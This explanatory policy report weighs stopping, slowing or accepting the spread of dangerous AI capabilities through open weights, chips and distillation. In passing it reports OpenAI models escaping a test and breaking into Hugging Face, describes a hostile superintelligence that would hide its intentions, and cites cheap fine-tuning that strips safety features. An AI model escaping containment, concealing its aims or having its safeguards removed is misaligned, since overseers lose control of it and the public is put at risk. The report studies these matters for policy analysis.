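# Whether the spread of dangerous AI capabilities through open weights and computing power can be governed or accepted

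## What it means to tolerate the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

AI capabilities diffuse when abilities that only a few leading developers' systems once had reach other companies, states and individuals. This happens when a developer publishes a model for download, when a rival catches up, when chips change hands, and by several other routes, some of them criminal. Most of what spreads is harmless or useful, but a small part could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and governments have to decide what to do about that part. They often tolerate its diffusion, meaning that they know about it and could at least slow it but choose not to.

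### Weights, and two ways of sharing them

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, describes a model as layers of simple connected units through which data passes. Each number is a weight, the strength of one connection, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged, and a single request takes a minute fraction of the computing that training took. Anyone who obtains a copy of the file therefore has the result of that training without having paid for it.

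One way developers can let other people use a model is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests through a website or an API (a connection that other programs can use). The provider can watch the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

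With open weights, the developer publishes the model file, and anyone may download, run and modify it. (People often call such models "open source", though most developers withhold the training data and code.) No order like the one in June could undo such a release. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but other people keep their copies and a determined person will find one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A leak has much the same result, since the developer cannot shut down systems that strangers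 build on the leaked weights (*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, 2025).

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The method a company uses to teach a model legal drafting also lets an attacker undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is a stronger defence, though others can put some of it back. The same report quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying that, within a month of the release of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein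 shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

"Anyone" needs a qualification, however. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models will run on a personal device while others require specialised hardware. For the very largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the added misuse risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute (chips or rented computing power) and expertise.

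DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its downloadable models, issued a release policy on 3 December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a model approved for hosted access under that policy is not automatically approved for download. DeepSeek plans to test models it is considering releasing for download with its online service's protections switched off, since downloaded copies would not have them.

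### The routes of diffusion, and how far a government's hand reaches

Chips are the easiest thing to control. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, repeats an argument from earlier work on compute that advanced chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold from buyers, and that very few firms make them. A government can block a sale if one of those firms is in its jurisdiction or an ally's. It can also restrict rented compute by requiring data centre owners to identify their customers and turn some away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, but observes that they did not prevent DeepSeek from developing highly competitive models.

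A government has leverage over a model's publication only just before the release, and only if the developer is within its reach. Beijing can forbid a Chinese company to publish, but Washington has to work indirectly, by penalising those who make or use the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out some years ago that open models also weaken chip controls, because someone else has already trained them, and fine-tuning takes far less compute.

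Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability, is harder to police. It works through hosted access as well as with open weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Providers can look for suspicious patterns of requests, and governments can press them to do so, but a thousand requests are hard to spot in ordinary traffic. Because distillation needs an existing model to copy from, it spreads the best capabilities without advancing them.

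A government can guard against the theft of model weights by setting security standards and giving companies classified intelligence about likely thieves. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Governments have the least control over independent development, in which another team works out how to build a similar model, often with less compute than the first team needed, because training methods keep improving. Short of regulating research itself, a state can do little about such a team except withhold chips.

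### Dangerous capabilities and marginal risk

In this report, a dangerous capability is one that would make it easier for someone to cause serious harm on a large scale. The debate is mostly about two examples. One is finding and exploiting software flaws, where a model finds an error in a program's code that would let an outsider in and writes the attack. The other is help with biological weapons, such as explaining how to obtain, produce or modify a pathogen.

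Cyber and biological threats differ in how hard they are to carry out and to defend against. Defenders can find and repair the same software flaws that attackers can find. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google system for finding unknown flaws, which reportedly foiled a real attempt to exploit one in 2025. A cyberattack can also take place entirely on computers, whereas a biological weapon has to be physically produced. NTIA warned that design information may not be the highest barrier, since production takes laboratory equipment and practical skill. But there is no equivalent of a software patch that a pathogen's victims can install overnight.

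Whether publishing a model that can do one of these things makes the world more dangerous depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing substitutes already make possible. Suppose a gang trying to break into hospital networks succeeds in 1 percent of attempts with tools it can already download, and a newly published model would raise this to 1.2 percent. The marginal risk of the release is the extra 0.2 percentage points. If the gang had no chance of success without the model, the marginal risk would be the full 1.2 percentage points.

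How much a release helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is and when the release happens. A sophisticated attacker who can obtain substitutes, such as a state agency with its own specialists, may gain almost nothing from a release that greatly helps an opportunistic attacker, who can misuse a capability only when it is cheap and easy to get. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This does not prove that the models are dangerous, but it means that NTIA's 2024 finding can no longer be assumed to hold for new models.

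One weakness of the concept, which Bengio and colleagues also point out, is that small additions accumulate. Ten releases that each add 0.2 percentage points would triple the gang's success rate from 1% to 3%, yet each would pass as a minor increment because earlier releases would count as available substitutes.

### Unnoticed, unstoppable, tolerated, promoted

When a dangerous capability spreads and no government intervenes, the inaction may not be a policy.

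Some dangerous capabilities spread unnoticed. Kembery writes of "hidden" models, which have dangerous capabilities but nobody has reported or registered with the authorities, and a competent theft of weights would go undetected. A government that doesn't know about this spread has not accepted it, and might act differently if it had better detection, even if its views stayed the same.

Other spread is unstoppable, meaning that the government knows about it but can do nothing to change the outcome. The clearest example is a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which could be controlled at least somewhat because a bomb requires enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even that control involved decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.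 This effort matters to the definition because officials who say they could not stop something often mean that they could have slowed it but chose not to do what that required. In those cases they tolerated the spread, though they have an obvious motive to call it unstoppable.

The American export rule of 13 January 2025 is an example of tolerated spread. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, recounts how the Biden administration placed controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, but exempted models whose weights are public. Since the drafters wrote an exemption for open models, they deliberately chose to leave them unrestricted, though they could have put some obstacle in front of American developers, if not foreign ones. The Commerce Department later rescinded the rule.

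Promotion goes further than tolerance, because the government wants the spread and encourages it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions that the same speech also called for security and controllability, and he thinks Beijing has not settled how to balance these with openness. A government that merely tolerates open releases may act once restraint becomes easier or the danger clearer, whereas one that promotes them has to give up something it values to restrict them.

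A single release can also move from one category to another. The day before publication, a government that knows of the plan and has power over the developer is tolerating the release, but a week later it can no longer stop the spread. Decisions about open weights therefore have a deadline that decisions about future chip sales and rented compute do not, because a government can tighten the rules on those next year if it regrets this year's leniency.

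### Bargain or resignation

When two rival governments both tolerate some spread, each may have separately given up on controlling it, or they may be keeping a tacit bargain, in which each holds back because the other does, without a written or declared agreement. A government can give up on its own if it concludes that the burdens of controls would outweigh their benefits. It then takes its rival's conduct into account only as a given, as it would the weather.

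Suppose that developers in two rival states all keep their best biology models unpublished. There may be a bargain in which each state holds its developers back because the other does, or the developers may only be protecting their revenue. If there is a bargain, a release on one side should loosen restraint on the other. Evidence of a bargain therefore has to show that one side's conduct depends on the other's, but it need not include a meeting or a document. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows that states could come to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage without explicit coordination, though it also recommends formal or informal agreements.

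### Four views, and the facts that divide them

Some people want to stop the spread because they think enough people wish to do massive harm that the most dangerous capabilities must stay in few hands. Others, including Toner in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, expect the capabilities to get out eventually. They want to slow the spread and use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to build defences. Those who welcome the spread, including the Cato Institute in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, argue that government restriction currently threatens innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. A fourth group would exchange access to chips or models for a rival's concessions, though Chatham House is doubtful about using export controls this way.

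The disagreement is partly about how much risk a society should bear for the sake of openness, which measurement can't settle. Much of the rest is about facts, such as how long it takes an open-weight model to match a dangerous capability at the frontier, and who can then afford to run that model. If the gap is a few months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for cyber capabilities in an assessment that Hedlin cites, preparation has to be very quick and prohibition achieves little unless controls can lengthen the gap. Whether they can depends on chips as well as weights. It also matters who is delayed when a model is withheld, since sophisticated attackers may find a substitute while a hospital's security staff wait for permission. The case for trading restraint depends on whether the United States or China has ever held back, or would hold back, because the other did.

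## The case for stopping the spread

People who want to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities call their policy nonproliferation, a word they take from arms control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set it out at length. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

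1. Advanced AI will let small groups kill on a huge scale or cripple essential services, which until now only states could do.
2. Some people want to do this and will try.
3. In biology, and in attacks on power and water systems, the attacker has the advantage, so giving everyone the same model does not even things out.
4. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor its users or take it back.
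5. Governments must therefore prevent the release of models above a certain level of capability. They must also control chips and guard unpublished weights, so that terrorists cannot get such a model another way.

Toner rejects the conclusion but agrees that AI could make such attacks much easier and that someone would attempt them.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They think a similar group guided by AI could do far worse with a pathogen because, unlike sarin, it copies itself. Aum is a slightly awkward example, because a determined group using a chemical weapon in a crowded subway killed only 13 people, which suggests that making and spreading an agent well is hard. AI would have to help with that practical work too, and there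 is some evidence that it can. By 2025, several leading models outscored expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, though answering questions about lab work is easier than doing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the attacker's advantage with pathogens, which spread much faster than vaccines can be developed. Operators of power and water systems often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, because they cannot switch the systems off or the software's maker has gone out of business. Where defenders have the advantage, Hendrycks and colleagues want the technology to spread widely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (2026) makes a similar exception, proposing to keep only the most capable tier of models closed.

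Developers already lose control of models once they publish the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and thousands of models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a model can become more capable after release, as users find better ways to train and run it, so a test at release may understate the danger.

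### Rival states and rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect nonproliferation to keep advanced AI from China. They distinguish rival states from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A great power has a lot to lose, so its rivals can restrain it by threatening to sabotage an AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists are less predictable, so the only reliable way to restrain them is to limit what they can do.

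This explains why they ask AI companies for less security than one might expect. It should stop a well-funded terrorist group, or an employee who believes that weights should be free, but they think it can't plausibly stop the best intelligence services. At most American AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and rules strict enough to stop Beijing would drive many of them abroad. On this view, publishing a model that can help build weapons may be far worse than letting Beijing steal it, because theft gives it to one more government while publication also makes it available to every terrorist group.

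### Treating chips like enriched uranium

The main historical precedent for stopping the spread is the control of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. AI chips are also physical and hard to make, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that quantity matters in both cases. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

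Under their scheme, anyone selling such chips would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped old ones. New built-in software could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country, or stop working unless it regularly received new authorisation. Companies would give access to weights only to staff who need it, and states would agree on a "red line" against publishing any model with an expert virologist's abilities. Hosted access would continue, with identity checks for researchers who need hazardous biology capabilities.

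The comparison with uranium has limits. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compute is scarce in a similar way, but nuclear programmes have a sharp line between civil and military use, which AI lacks. Unlike uranium, models can also be copied, and chip controls do little to contain one that has already been published. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a few chips are enough to run a leading model. Preventing the spread of trained models therefore depends on the ban on release.

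### An estimate of the deaths

A 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, considers models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published them and hosted ones had good safeguards. This figure is an average over many possible futures, most of them without a pandemic.

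The calculation starts from COVID-19, which the author takes to have killed about 30 million people, and a guess that the open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.33 points, or some chance of pandemics much deadlier than COVID. The author stresses that rare extreme outcomes account for much of the risk, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others. The figure depends heavily on how many bioterrorists with even slight competence exist, and the author calls it quite uncertain.

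Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, the post puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that damage, open release would have to raise GDP by around 0.1 to 1 percent compared with hosted access to the same models, and the author doubts that it would.

Yet the author thinks the benefits of releasing these models probably outweigh the harms, because release might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Open weights let safety researchers outside the big companies study and retrain capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the risk of takeover at roughly 30 percent and estimates that perhaps 20 percent of humanity will die, in expectation, from takeover and other causes. Cutting that 20 percent by one hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 people in expectation, which equals eight years of the estimated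 pandemic deaths. The author would not campaign for release, which would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but also advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against it.

Nobody knows whether open weights provide even that hundredth of a point. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with small ones, which will become dangerous later. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain, and had already acknowledged in the post that it would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

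### Models that nobody controls

The same author expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research substantially (perhaps making progress in training methods 1.5 times faster) or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The worry then is loss of control, in which an AI system acts independently and the people responsible for it cannot stop it. A careful company may manage this risk in its own data centres, but once a model is published, anyone can run it without precautions.

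A forum writer makes this point in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, but opposes regulating open models for now. The essay includes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. He expects that by the time an open model becomes that dangerous, governments will have far stronger systems, which would probably find any terrorist group using it. The forum writer answers that this would take something close to worldwide surveillance, and that help with biological weapons is arriving well before such systems. The timing is a problem for Kokotajlo's answer, because governments would need to have the stronger systems deployed and watching before the first serious attempt.

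Barnett would prevent such models from being trained. Once one exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, since even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster of chips big enough to run it. Toner criticizes nonproliferation but makes an exception for loss of control, because people have long dealt with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

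### Anthropic's narrower position

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to matching the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement.

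Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of misuse, for the reasons in step 4, but argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce it, since terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead deny China powerful chips, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He mainly fears an authoritarian government having the strongest AI, whether or not it publishes the weights, so his chip policy has a different main target from that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

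Amodei wants to use tests to determine how dangerous open models are. Mandatory testing protects against dangerous open weights only if models that fail can be barred from publication, and such a rule would work much like the red line on virologist models. He also disputes the letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily favours defenders and, like Hendrycks and colleagues, fears that attackers will have the advantage in biology.

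Anthropic sells hosted access to its models, so restrictions on open competitors could benefit it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep smaller ones out. This concern doesn't refute the argument about biology, but it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set and run the tests.

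### Cheaper training and closer surveillance

A ban on a fixed level of capability becomes harder to enforce over time, because the computing power needed to train a model to that level keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the faster rate. Inspectors would at first have to check a few enormous data centres, and later university departments and people's homes. Toner imagines a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium, until officials have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land because the soil contains traces of uranium.

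Barnett accepts much of this and agrees that controls on compute would probably fail if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. Barnett proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, which could involve tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance this research, so the restrictions might spare everyone else some surveillance. They would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

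Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) deals with falling costs by changing the threshold. The framework would initially cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says a threshold based on capability may make sense later. A capability threshold would keep the definition up to date, but officials would still have to find the small developers who had crossed it.

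Hendrycks and colleagues reply more simply that the controls need not last forever. They call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and want governments to use the time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but this passage suggests that they and Toner disagree less than she thinks. However, the shorter the controls last, the more the policy becomes one of slowing the spread rather than stopping it.

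### If another country publishes

If Washington forbids American companies to publish a dangerous model but a Chinese company publishes one just as capable, terrorists can download the Chinese model, and Americans will have given up the benefits of openness without becoming safer.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the red line must be international, and that governments have selfish reasons to agree. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms while remaining their rival. Amodei likewise says that testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks Beijing might agree because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes managing the misuse of open weights as "a shared international interest".

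But a shared interest may not produce an agreement. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together since 2019, and essays from their dialogue still treat coordination against misuse by non-state actors as a question to explore. Barnett thinks lasting restraint requires international verification, since a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

A ban on publication is at least easier to verify than a ban on training. The US government would soon notice if a Chinese company put a powerful model online, but it might miss a secret training run. The two governments could still disagree about whether the ban covered the model, and by the time they settled the question, it would be too late to withdraw the model.

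### What the argument has to establish

Defenders of nonproliferation need a test that can identify a dangerous model before its release, and they need to apply it while substitutes are still scarce. The 2025 forum post shows that they may have little time to do so. It gives perhaps a 35 percent chance that OpenAI's o3, which was already available without the relevant safeguards, could substantially help amateurs make such weapons. If o3 could, publishing a similar model would add less risk than the figure of 100,000 deaths suggests.

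They also have to bring nearly every capable developer under the rules and show that the delay justifies the controls. The post's estimate implies that keeping all such models unpublished for two years would save about 200,000 lives in expectation, plus any that better defences saved later. Simpler measures might save some of those lives. The author thinks stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not from models that can do advanced weapons research. If the controls held for only two months, they would save about 17,000 lives in expectation, and governments would still have had to build a system of chip licences, inspections and international agreements.

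## The case for slowing the spread and using the time to prepare

A control on dangerous models that holds for only a year fails to stop their spread, but if the spread was coming anyway, it gives people a year to prepare. Some security agencies may already think this way about hacking. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking capabilities in benign hands.

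### Why permanent denial gets harder

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from the falling cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability, even as the cost of training the world's best model rises. The cost falls because chips do more calculations per dollar and better training methods need fewer calculations. These savings multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as much computing and the methods need a third as much of it, the cost falls to a sixth. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

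Because of these trends, Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to track the most powerful systems can keep watching the few companies with enormous data centres. But if it is worried about terrorists, it has to watch everyone who can afford to reach a particular level of capability, such as enough to help a novice to engineer smallpox. A rule written in 2020 for models trained with more computing power than GPT-3 would have applied to hardly anyone. By 2024, according to Bernardi and colleagues, 29 organisations had trained 56 such models.

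So permanently denying access to a capability means controlling more and more people, as Toner's comparison with uranium was meant to show. Her argument doesn't depend on open weights, since other developers would eventually train similar models even if nobody published one. It also explains why she thinks chip export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement but might limit how many players can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

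Toner complains that many supporters of open models stop here, as though showing that a ban would fail made the danger go away.

### What to do with the buffer

During the adaptation buffer, the best models show what attackers will soon be able to do with cheaper ones. Toner wants governments and companies to use that time to build defences, for example by helping utilities rework their security and by stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. Much of the work doesn't require AI. She accepts that defenders can sometimes use a newer model against attackers who have an older one, but thinks this is only part of a strategy.

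Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous AI ability spreads. If a leading model first shows the ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July, defenders have six months. Delaying the open release until the following January would give them a year, and so would a reliable forecast made the previous July. Toner therefore favours some "precautionary friction" before open releases, and she finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want little more than a delay of a year or two. She also values trials that measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons. When she wrote, OpenAI had already said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so in her view the buffer for that ability had begun.

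Bernardi and colleagues had already made the more general case for societal adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. They compare it to building flood defences in climate policy, which is a separate task from cutting emissions. They trace harm through five stages: a model's development, its diffusion, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three.

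In their example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, gets into the company's files and sells them to a foreign state. The company could make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It could train them to spot such emails and let very few people open the sensitive files (defence). It could also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft is worth less to the buyer (remedy). None of these measures requires knowing which model the criminal used or where it came from.

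Adaptation also appeals to people who like openness. Training a model to know nothing about virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as terrorists, whereas a better-defended society can let both use a model that knows the subject. But Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. She writes, "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI brings several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

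### Waiting for the first foreshock

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI takeover, doubts that open weights can last but would not spend any effort on restricting them now. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives a political reason. People resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then rush to act, perhaps too forcefully, once one has begun. He therefore argues that anyone with limited influence should save it for dangers whose first visible harm would come too late for people to respond. He thinks takeover is one of these because a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

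He thinks criminal hacking is different. Hundreds of people already get hacked every day. If open models make this much worse, he expects billions of dollars in damage, some lawsuits, and then a government ban on open weights, long before the internet collapses.

Alexander extends the argument to biological weapons. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so that a campaign of anthrax letters kills two people instead of one. He expects even that to make the government panic. He calls such an event the "first foreshock"; others in AI safety would call it a warning shot.

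Alexander admits that this sounds callous. But he thinks the companies and enthusiasts who support open weights would defeat a ban today, and he has some sympathy for them, because a downloaded model is the only kind its user truly owns. A ban will also be unnecessary if defenders can cope without one.

### Whether harm would grow gradually

For hacking, the premise is plausible. Attacks happen constantly, so a rise in their number or severity should show up early.

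Biology is a harder case because the zero median describes a typical attack, and the worry is about a very unusual one. Anthrax does not usually pass from person to person, so an attacker who becomes twice as competent might kill roughly twice as many people. But an outbreak of a contagious disease dies out if each infected person infects slightly fewer than one other on average, and can grow into an epidemic if the number is slightly above one. A small gain in skill could therefore make the difference between an attack that hardly anyone notices and a pandemic, with nothing in between to serve as a warning.

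Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that nobody may attempt a bioterrorist attack between the time AI can double its effect and the time AI can multiply it by a thousand, because such attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention.

Invented numbers can illustrate the strength of this reply. Suppose someone attempts a biological attack once every two years on average, at random times, and AI's effect takes one year to grow from twofold to a thousandfold. The chance that nobody tries during that year is about 61 percent. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the chance falls to 37 percent. However, an attack only serves as a warning about AI if people discover that AI was involved, and someone who runs an open model at home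 leaves no records with a provider. If investigators discovered AI's role in half of the attacks, the chance of a year without warning would return to 61 percent.

It also matters whom the models help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* treats this as the central question about the risk, and it bears on Alexander's premise too. If models mostly help people with no training, several clumsy attempts might come before a competent one, but if they mostly help trained biologists, the first attempt might be competent.

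### Whether governments would react as expected

Alexander's argument also depends on the first harm leading to the right restrictions, and there were two partial tests of this in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI admitted this, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let officials restrict or shut down the most powerful models. But there was no general turn against open weights. In August, thezvi's *AI #181* quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcoming a small open-weight model from Meta as "another win for American innovation".

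This is only weak evidence against Alexander, because the attacking models were closed. The incident even gave supporters of open weights an example to cite. Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on leading closed models blocked their requests, so they turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Aspen Digital, 2026). Politicians may therefore draw a different lesson from a disaster than forecasters expected.

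The other test did involve open weights. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That month China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot then reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. They link these changes more to signals from Beijing than to the attacks. Still, fairly modest harm came before considerable restraint, roughly as Alexander predicts. The restraint came without a catastrophe or a panic, so early action may be less hopeless than he thinks, at least in China.

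Moonshot's restraint had limits. The company told reporters that removing cyber-related training data had lowered its new model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent, but nobody has independently checked this result. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model still did better than its predecessor. The filtering also covered hacking, not biology. If alarm about hacking leads only to rules about hacking, it won't provide the protection against biological weapons that Alexander wants from it.

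A ban imposed after the first harm cannot recall the models people have already downloaded. Alexander's plan is safe only if society can tolerate the most dangerous model in circulation on the day of the ban, including whatever people later learn to do with it. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking.

### Preparing before the harm or reacting after it

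Toner wants defences prepared before anyone gets hurt, while Alexander expects governments to act afterwards, by restricting models. A ban passed in the week after an attack would not provide a stockpile of masks or repair a water company's software, which can take years. But Alexander's objections to acting early apply mostly to bans. The companies that sign open letters defending open weights have no reason to oppose stockpiling masks, so someone could agree with Alexander about bans and with Toner about defences.

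But if his theory of politics is right, it is a problem for her argument, because preparation also costs money before there are any victims, and people may put it off for the same reasons. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They blame such delays on poor communication between the groups involved and on institutions that lack the money, skills or authority to respond. They add that some measures need international coordination.

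### Who has to use the time

A buffer helps only if people use the time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately created one by withholding its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to about 50 partners to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after a month that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Some maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

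*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026). Although the share known to be repaired had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, the number of reported flaws with no known repair had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anyone with a similar model could find many of the same flaws.

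These figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and the company may miss repairs that nobody announces. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found in September that Anthropic gave the number of repairs as 421 in one place and 202 in another. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

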